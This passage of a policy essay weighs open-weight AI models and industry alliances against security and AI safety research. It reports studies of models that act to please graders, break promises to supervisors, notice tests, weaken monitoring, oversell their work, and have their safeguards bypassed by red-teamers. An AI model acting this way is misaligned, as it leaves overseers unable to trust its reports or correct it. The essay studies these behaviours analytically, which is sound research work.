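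The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They point out that closed models can be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for problems and develop safeguards.

The first argument is strong, but it supports any way of giving defenders access to capable models, including vetted access. The break-in at Hugging Face confirms the warning about closed models, but it doesn't show that open models are safer.

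The argument about safeguards relies on a comparison with open source software that only partly works. Maintainers can fix a flaw that outsiders find in a program, and everyone who installs the fix is safer. A developer can also publish a better version of a model after outsiders find that it helps criminals, but the criminals have no reason to switch.

Accounts of who signed the letter conflict because the list kept growing while the date at the top stayed the same. The letter had 25 signatories on its first day, 24 July, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* correctly reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Google and OpenAI had signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories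 on 2 August and wrote that OpenAI signed later. The August version of the letter lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic.

Anthropic's absence from the letter attracted suspicion. Days earlier, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Amodei answered such accusations in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

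His objection concerns the most capable models. Developers can't easily put guardrails on released weights or monitor how people use them, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". He therefore wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He says the testing would have to include China to be effective.

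Amodei and the signatories agree that a release is irreversible, and both oppose a general ban. They disagree about whether giving everyone the same capabilities helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

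In software, much depends on how quickly maintainers repair flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and attackers can find 10 of them with the tools they have. After a developer releases a new model, attackers and maintainers can both find the same 80. If the maintainers repair a share *r* of these before the attackers use them, the attackers have 80 × (1 − *r*) left. The release leaves them worse off only if

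80 × (1 − *r*) < 10

which means that the maintainers must repair more than 87.5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the upper limit of the patching rate that the head of Endor Labs gave at Akrites' launch, attackers in this example would have 76 usable flaws instead of 10.

Early access for vetted defenders makes a later release safer by raising *r* before attackers get the model. Paying for repairs, as Akrites' members do, has the same effect. The calculation is unfavorable to open weights because it assumes that attackers could not otherwise find the other 70 flaws. If another developer is about to release an equally capable model, withholding this one gives the maintainers only a little more time.

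### Safeguards before release

Z.ai released the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, after a two-week delay for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters.

Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Those systems work on Z.ai's own service, but people who run the weights elsewhere can leave them out. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found that safeguards did little to impede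 its tests of earlier open models.

Training a model to refuse tends to leave the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and later training can weaken the refusals. A developer can try to avoid this by removing the relevant text before training, so the model never learns it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For safety, they measured "proxy knowledge", which is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

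Their filter had two stages. Software first checked each document for terms from a blocklist, and the roughly 92 per cent of documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest as documents to keep or remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, and added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document.

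The standard test for measuring the result was multiple choice with four options, and picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a version that never shows the model the options side by side.

On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities did not noticeably decline. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. The existing safeguards also weakened quickly when the team retrained the models on harmless encyclopedia text. A company like the online shop could therefore remove a safeguard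 by accident while adapting a model to its own work.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards withstood the team's strongest attack. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. They suggest that good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since the set they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create.

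The method also conflicts with a fully open release. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the text they had filtered out, because releasing it would give others a collection of the material they wanted to keep from the models. An alliance that did the same could publish the filter's rules and the remaining text, but outsiders could not fully check what it had removed.

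Filtering also does not suppress every kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with those of other studies, in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies. Hacking may be hard to filter out because much of the skill is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

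### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 amid growing fears of AI-powered attacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

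| Model | Score on a hacking test | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 67% |
| K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| K3.1 Pro after the removal | 81% | 19% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, but it reversed only 9.5 of the 57.5 points that K3.1 Pro had gained over K3, or about a sixth. Someone who moved from K3 to the final version would still get a much more capable hacking tool.

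The reduction may also be less durable than the one O'Brien and colleagues achieved. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, it would retain what K3 had learned about hacking, and later training might restore some of the lost ability. Testing the stronger method would have required Moonshot to train a new base model on filtered text, at far greater cost.

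K3 is also the wrong baseline for judging the added risk. By the time Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, attackers could already download GLM-5.3, which CAISI had rated in September as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. K3.1 Pro added little risk if GLM-5.3 would also score about 80 per cent on this test, but a lot, despite the removal, if GLM-5.3 would score 50 per cent. A developer who publishes a hacking score should therefore also report the score of the best open model already available.

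Such a reduction also hinders defenders, because they often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. Ideally, a developer would reduce a model's ability to write attacks without reducing its ability to analyse them, which is what Hugging Face needed. A single hacking score can't show whether Moonshot did this.

### US and EU policy in December 2026

American companies could still release and use open-weight models in December 2026, but the federal government had not settled its long-term policy. In June President Trump signed an order that lets the government access certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies a framework for these reviews. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), it asks developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for voluntary testing. *White House AI vetting plan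 to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported that open models would be exempt. Xinhua's sources said the government might review an open-weight model later if its abilities improved sharply.

This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release is most valuable when the developer can't withdraw the model. It may have made little difference in August, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and outside the framework. It would matter much more if an American developer released an open model as capable as the best closed ones.

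Later documents left the question open. In August the White House listed 15 critical technologies, and open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In September Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the issue had received surprisingly little attention, and urged the government to make safer American open-weight models a national priority. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

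The European Union does not ban open weights either, but its AI Act is nearly the opposite of the American framework. The Act exempts free and open source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, though their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are open.

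That threshold is about 440 times the computation O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models, so their evidence for filtering comes from models far smaller than the ones these duties cover. Open-weight developers also have fewer ways to comply after release. They have to do most of their risk reduction before anyone downloads the weights, whereas the provider of a closed model can add a guardrail when it discovers a new risk.

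## Judging the effect on AI safety research

AI safety research studies whether models behave as people intend. It overlaps with the cyber defence that most alliance members work on, but it also covers failures that involve no attacker. For example, the online shop's agent might start closing complaints without settling them because its training rewarded closed cases. The shop's security tools would have nothing to block, since nobody has attacked the shop and the agent has stayed within its permissions. Safety researchers would try to find out why the model does this and whether other models do it too.

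An alliance helps AI safety research if a study needed something the alliance released and nobody would have released it otherwise. An alliance may advertise a useful release that it had nothing to do with.

### How researchers use what others release

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show why the model acted as it did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that do what they believe a grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two training versions of OpenAI's o3 model wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Someone who read only the written reasoning would have missed some of those actions.

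Researchers can look for the missing cases in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Højmark and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic. In one, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In the other, researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of graders. The model's behaviour changed and its training scores fell, which suggests that the representation had been affecting its behaviour.

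Outsiders couldn't run these experiments because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, but anyone can try them on a model with open weights. Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the origins of a model's reasoning. Ai2 picked these examples to promote its work, but outsiders would find it very hard to trace the origins of a closed model's reasoning, because they can't see how the model changed during training.

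Researchers can also retrain an open model to test an explanation. Højmark and colleagues examined whether a model that has learned to cheat on tests also pays more attention to graders on other tasks. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and a language model wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and manuals about coding style for the experiment. In one set of documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks and users preferred single ones. The other set reversed the preferences. The team trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. It then calculated:

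gap = (rate of double quotes when only the grader prefers them) − (rate of double quotes when only users prefer them)

A positive gap means the model favored the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might act as if users shared it. Across the features the team tested, the average gap was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat in training.

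This experiment needed weights the team could change. Højmark and colleagues could have described the preferences in a prompt, but the model might have treated the description as false or as evidence of a test. Because OpenAI published the weights, another team can repeat this part of the study without asking permission.

A second team can also repeat a test on exactly the same model, even after the developer has replaced it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes tests of the raw weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Lawfare reports that 19 per cent of DeepSeek's answers to ordinary coding requests contained security flaws, compared with 16 per cent for a Western open model. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek's figure rose to 27 per cent.

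Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* reports a similar test of four Chinese models and one American model. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user seemed to work for the US government, and one produced 130 per cent more flaws. The American model showed no such effect. This supports the earlier result but isn't an exact replication, because the models and the political triggers were different. To replicate it exactly, a team could download R1 and use the original prompts. It would need about 430 answers with the Tibet wording and 430 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27 per cent.

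Running the same evaluation on many models depends least on open weights, because researchers can test closed models through their APIs. Anthropic tested more than a dozen models for harmful compliance and for acting against a user's instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a code change. These included closed models from OpenAI and Google as well as the open-weight DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Researchers can rerun the tests on the open-weight models years later, when the closed ones may no longer be available.

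Agreement on what to test can matter more than access to weights. In June 2025 MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, announced a joint project to create an open standard for evaluating agents' reliability. It had asked participants to imagine launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund, much like the shop's. The 23 named contributors included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none of which later joined the Open Secure AI Alliance. The AI Alliance works on a related problem with CUBE, a standard for packaging benchmarks that comes with a harness for running agents on them.

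Some safety research needs records of agents at work rather than access to a model. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses SWE-chat, a dataset of coding agents' sessions. In 1.9 per cent of sessions, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, and in 1.8 per cent it seriously oversold its work. The figures can't be used to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. If the 1.9 per cent rate held for the 200,000 sessions that Uber's agents run each day, there would be about 3,800 such cases a day. An anonymised sample of logs from such sessions might help safety researchers more than another code scanner.

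### Whose models researchers use

The closest thing to a count of the models used in safety papers is *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), which covers all of science. It searched 21 million articles and identified 157,446 from January 2023 to June 2026 whose authors had used language models in their research. Software decided whether authors had used a model or only mentioned it, and was right 89 per cent of the time in tests. The table shows the share of papers that used each model family in the first half of 2026, and whether its developer was on the Open Secure AI Alliance's October list.

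| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several | Developer on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% | No |
| Qwen | 22.0% | 62.1% | No |
| Llama | 8.6% | 41.3% | No |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% | No |
| Gemma | 1.9% | 14.6% | No |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% | Yes |
| gpt-oss | 0.7% | 6.4% | No |
| Kimi | 0.1% | 4.8% | No |
| Other open-weight models | 7.0% | 31.2% | Varies |

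Safety evaluations often compare models, so the papers using several families are probably the better guide. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears in almost as many of those papers as GPT does. NVIDIA's Nemotron isn't listed separately. The data ends a month before the alliance began, so it provides a baseline but no evidence of what the alliance achieved.

Among papers that used only one model family, 44 per cent chose an open-weight model, and about three-fifths of those chose a Chinese one. Researchers in China account for much of the use of Chinese models. After adjusting for other factors, Dunivin estimates that 37.1 per cent of papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2 per cent used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5 per cent used a non-Chinese one.

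If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, results from the older versions would gradually become less relevant to new models. A result found only in Qwen might reflect something peculiar to Alibaba's training. Strong open models from several countries would reduce both problems, which is one of the better safety arguments for the Nemotron Coalition. Nemotron 4 would help only if it were good enough for researchers to choose it.

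### A study that needed OpenAI's own checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues got their most important result from o3, a closed model. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, used checkpoints from different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

The team again trained copies of each checkpoint on opposing sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The model then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

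| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The last column gives the ratio of the odds of breaking the promise, p / (1 − p), in the two conditions. For the later checkpoint, the ratio is (0.87 / 0.13) ÷ (0.09 / 0.91), or about 68. Højmark and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio in their coding-style tests because a percentage already near 0 or 100 can't move much further.

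Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the later gap. The individual rates are harder to interpret because all the documents discussed honesty, and both sets made the earlier checkpoint break fewer promises than before. The comparison between the sets is more informative. It fits a broader pattern across 14 coding evaluations, in which later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader, while comparisons that left the grader out changed much less. The result does not show how often the o3 that OpenAI released breaks promises.

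No open release could have replaced those checkpoints. The finding is that the behaviour grew during the training of one of OpenAI's leading models, so researchers needed several versions from that training run. They can do similar work with Olmicro's checkpoints, but those come from base models with at most 2.7 billion parameters. A future release with checkpoints from a large reinforcement learning run would be a much closer substitute, though researchers would still be studying a different model.

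Apollo's researchers got access by working directly with OpenAI, which does not belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. Working with a developer can give researchers access to models that no alliance can offer, but it requires the developer's consent. Other teams can't repeat the main experiment unless OpenAI gives them the same access.

### Whether findings carry over to closed models

A research method can carry over from open models to closed ones even when a particular result does not. Before using their method on o3, Højmark and colleagues tested it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. Outsiders can check this test because gpt-oss-120b is open, which gives them more reason to trust the o3 result.

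An explanation of a model's behaviour is more likely to apply to other models if it depends on something most developers do. For example, many developers train models against automated graders, and Højmark and colleagues cite signs of grader awareness in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The exact rate of a behaviour is less likely to carry over. Booz Allen found a weakness in three of the four Chinese models it tested but not in the American one.

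Stronger models may also recognise tests that weaker ones do not. In one example, GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader and the user wanted different coding styles, concluded it was being tested, and wrote the code the user wanted. A researcher who developed that test on a weaker open model might mistake this response for good behaviour.

Mozilla reports that open models lag closed ones by about four months, which is short enough for them to remain useful stand-ins for many abilities. But the two may be trained differently, and a closed product has guardrails around the model that a downloaded copy lacks. The safest approach is to make a prediction with the open model and then test it on closed ones. Suppose retraining an open model suggests that agents close complaints early when they believe speed earns a higher score. Researchers could give several closed models the same complaints, with and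 without a line saying that speed counts. If most of them close more complaints early when the line is included, the explanation probably isn't specific to the open model.

Findings about open models also matter because so many people use those models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends measuring how much harm an open model could do after someone retrains it for misuse. The open model is the right one to study for that question, whether or not the result applies to Claude or GPT.

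### Whether the work would exist without the alliance

None of the models in the studies above came from the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its members, such as CrowdStrike, appear in them mainly as researchers. Most of the tools that members brought to the alliance were in use or in preparation before it began.

| Contribution | Before the launch on 27 July 2026 | What the alliance may have added |
|---|---|---|
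| Safetensors | Developers already used it widely | Publicity |
| garak | NVIDIA staff had shown it at a security conference | Users among the members |
| PyRIT | Microsoft had already published it | Users among the members |
| NOOA | NVIDIA published the paper five days earlier | Users, and perhaps the timing |
| Cognition's evaluation | Cognition announced results on 9 July | A wider audience |
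| SAFE | Members had not yet proposed it | The draft itself |

Garak is an easy case because it predates the alliance. NVIDIA staff had already demonstrated it at DEF CON, a security conference, with nearly 120 ways of attacking a model. The presenters included Leon Derczynski, who later co-wrote the NOOA paper.

NOOA is harder to judge, because a company can time a release to coincide with a launch. The software and experiments clearly took longer than five days, so the alliance can't have been the reason NVIDIA started the project. The alliance might have been a reason to finish the project in July or to publish it under an open licence, but only people inside NVIDIA would know.

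An alliance can still make an existing tool more useful by paying for research, sharing maintenance, making tools work together or finding users. In its launch statement, NVIDIA urges companies and governments to invest in datasets and evaluation frameworks, but neither the statement nor the August announcement offers researchers money. The evidence on compatibility is better, since Okta is developing examples of how agents in NVIDIA's OpenShell can connect securely to business applications. Such work is easier when companies already have a reason to talk to each other, though Okta and NVIDIA could have done it as ordinary business partners.

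SAFE, the proposed system for sharing incident reports, is the clearest addition by the alliance itself, and could become the most useful one for safety research. A report of an agent that kept probing a system without permission would be evidence about both the model's behaviour and a security failure. If SAFE released enough detail, researchers could compare such reports across companies, as they compare sessions in SWE-chat.

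### Cognition's trustworthiness evaluation

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, builds its own models by retraining open-weight ones from Moonshot. It contributed the work closest to safety research, an evaluation that it says looks for models that spread propaganda, carry out questionable requests, or write less secure code for some users than for others.

Cognition (2026) announced that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 completed 87 per cent of tasks that other models refuse over human rights concerns. Cognition had trained its own version, SWE-1.7, specifically on trustworthiness, and said it matched US models on the evaluations. In one surveillance scenario, Cognition ran each model eight times in its coding harness. K2.7 carried out the request every time, while SWE-1.7 refused every time and pointed out civil rights and privacy problems.

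Such a clean split is very unlikely to be luck, but eight refusals don't prove that SWE-1.7 always refuses. If it complied 31 per cent of the time, it would still refuse eight times in a row in about one set of tests in 20. For the 87 per cent figure, Cognition counted tasks that other models refuse, so the comparison was bound to make K2.7 look more compliant than those models. The figure is not the share of all harmful requests that K2.7 would carry out.

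Cognition concludes that these risks "aren't inherent to open models" and that careful post-training can substantially reduce them. Its results support the narrower claim that one company could reduce them in one model. People who download K2.7 and use it unchanged don't benefit from Cognition's post-training.

It's also hard to test a model for a quality that its developer trained it to show. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in particular settings. SWE-1.7 might have learned to refuse requests that resemble the evaluation while still complying with others. A team outside Cognition could check this with scenarios that Cognition had never seen, ideally with access to SWE-1.7's weights so that it could also examine the model's internals.

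The evaluation gives other companies a useful question to ask before they build on an open model. It also suits Cognition's business, which needs customers to trust products with a Chinese base model. That doesn't make the results wrong, but NVIDIA was too generous when it wrote that the evaluation "demonstrates these risks can be mitigated via post-training" without mentioning that Cognition had trained the model it tested.

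### Three worries about the alliances

Sponsors may steer research towards questions that help them sell products. NVIDIA's August announcement describes contributions from 19 members and uses the word "alignment" only for Cognition's. Three of the AI Alliance's five safety and governance projects are on testing and evaluation, and the other two are a user guide and a catalogue of teaching resources. These are useful to companies deploying AI, but they would not explain why a model's attention to graders grows during training.

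The best reply is that a sponsor can't control what people do with published weights. If the licence allows it, a researcher can use a Nemotron model to investigate a problem that embarrasses NVIDIA. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the Pythia models, is also a member of the Open Secure AI Alliance and could propose work that companies wouldn't. This reply is convincing for weights but less so for money and staff, because engineers whom an alliance pays to write permission tools aren't available to study why models break promises.

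Another worry is that "safety" will come to mean product security. NVIDIA put both "safety" and "security" in the title of its launch statement and presented NOOA as making "advanced AI safety capabilities more accessible". NOOA makes an agent easier to trace and test, but it doesn't show whether the agent's model has learned to deceive its users. A legislator who saw 120 companies joining an alliance for AI safety could easily overestimate how much work they were doing on deception.

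Security tools help with some safety problems. A sandbox limits an agent whether it misbehaves on its own or because an attacker has tricked it, and logs let researchers measure how often each happens. MLCommons plans to assess correctness, safety, security and control as separate categories. Alliances could also separate these categories when they report their work, which would let them credit security tools for their benefits without treating the tools as evidence about a model's intentions.

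Shared tools may also speed up capabilities more than they help safety. Cognition's training made the model refuse more requests, but it also produced a more capable agent. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the score on a demanding coding benchmark rose from 30.1 per cent for K2.7 to 42.3 per cent for SWE-1.7.

*Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) makes the worry more concrete. It describes a later model that Cognition trained from Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning. The model captured 27.3 per cent of the targets in ExploitGym, a test of carrying out cyberattacks. Its predecessor SWE-2, trained from the same base, captured 12.1 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 captured 34.5 per cent. The increase in hacking ability was largely a side effect, since Cognition mainly wanted better coding and attributes the increase partly to training in general intelligence and long tasks.

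The strongest reply is that harms, like benefits, should be attributed to an alliance only if it caused them. Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Cognition trained SWE-2.1 to improve its own product, so the alliance probably deserves no more blame for SWE-2.1 than credit for garak. That would change if companies began to rely on training environments or code that only an alliance had produced. Safety researchers also need capable agents, because a weak harness can make a dangerous model look harmless, so not every gain in capability is a loss for safety. But an alliance that publishes better training tools should say what it expects attackers to gain from them.

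### Measures an outsider could track

Counting members or downloads would reveal little about safety research. These measures would be more useful, and most already have a starting point.

| Measure | Starting point in 2026 | Sign of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Use of members' models in research | Mistral in 12.1% of papers using several families | A rising share in safety papers |
| Work on behaviour without an attacker | 1 of 19 contributors in August | More projects, with staff or money |
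| Material for studying training | No Nemotron 4 release yet | Checkpoints from reinforcement learning, and data that researchers may search |
| Records of agents' failures | SAFE is a draft | Published reports that researchers can analyse |
| Independent checks | Cognition tested its own model | Other teams repeat the results with new scenarios |

The first measure is fairly easy to collect because Dunivin has published the materials needed to repeat his count. Someone could run his software on safety papers alone and add a category for Nemotron.

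A higher share of safety papers using members' models wouldn't prove that the alliance made a difference, because researchers might have switched from one suitable model to another. Suppose 60 of 200 safety papers use members' models. If 45 of those could have used Qwen with no loss, only 15, or 7.5 per cent of the total, depended on the members' releases. Researchers could make the alliance's effect easier to judge by stating why they chose a model and what they would have used instead.

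Judging the alliance's effect on a tool requires comparing the tool with similar ones outside the alliance. If garak went from 20 outside contributors a quarter to 50 after the launch, while similar tools outside the alliance went from 20 to 40 over the same period, the alliance could claim credit for at most 10 of garak's 30 extra contributors, and even those might have come for other reasons.

Another useful measure would be the number of unflattering results that members publish about their own models. Cognition was frank about K2.7, but another company made that model. If a member reported that its own model broke promises to please a grader, and released the checkpoints so that others could investigate, it would give safety researchers something they now get mainly through private arrangements with closed labs.
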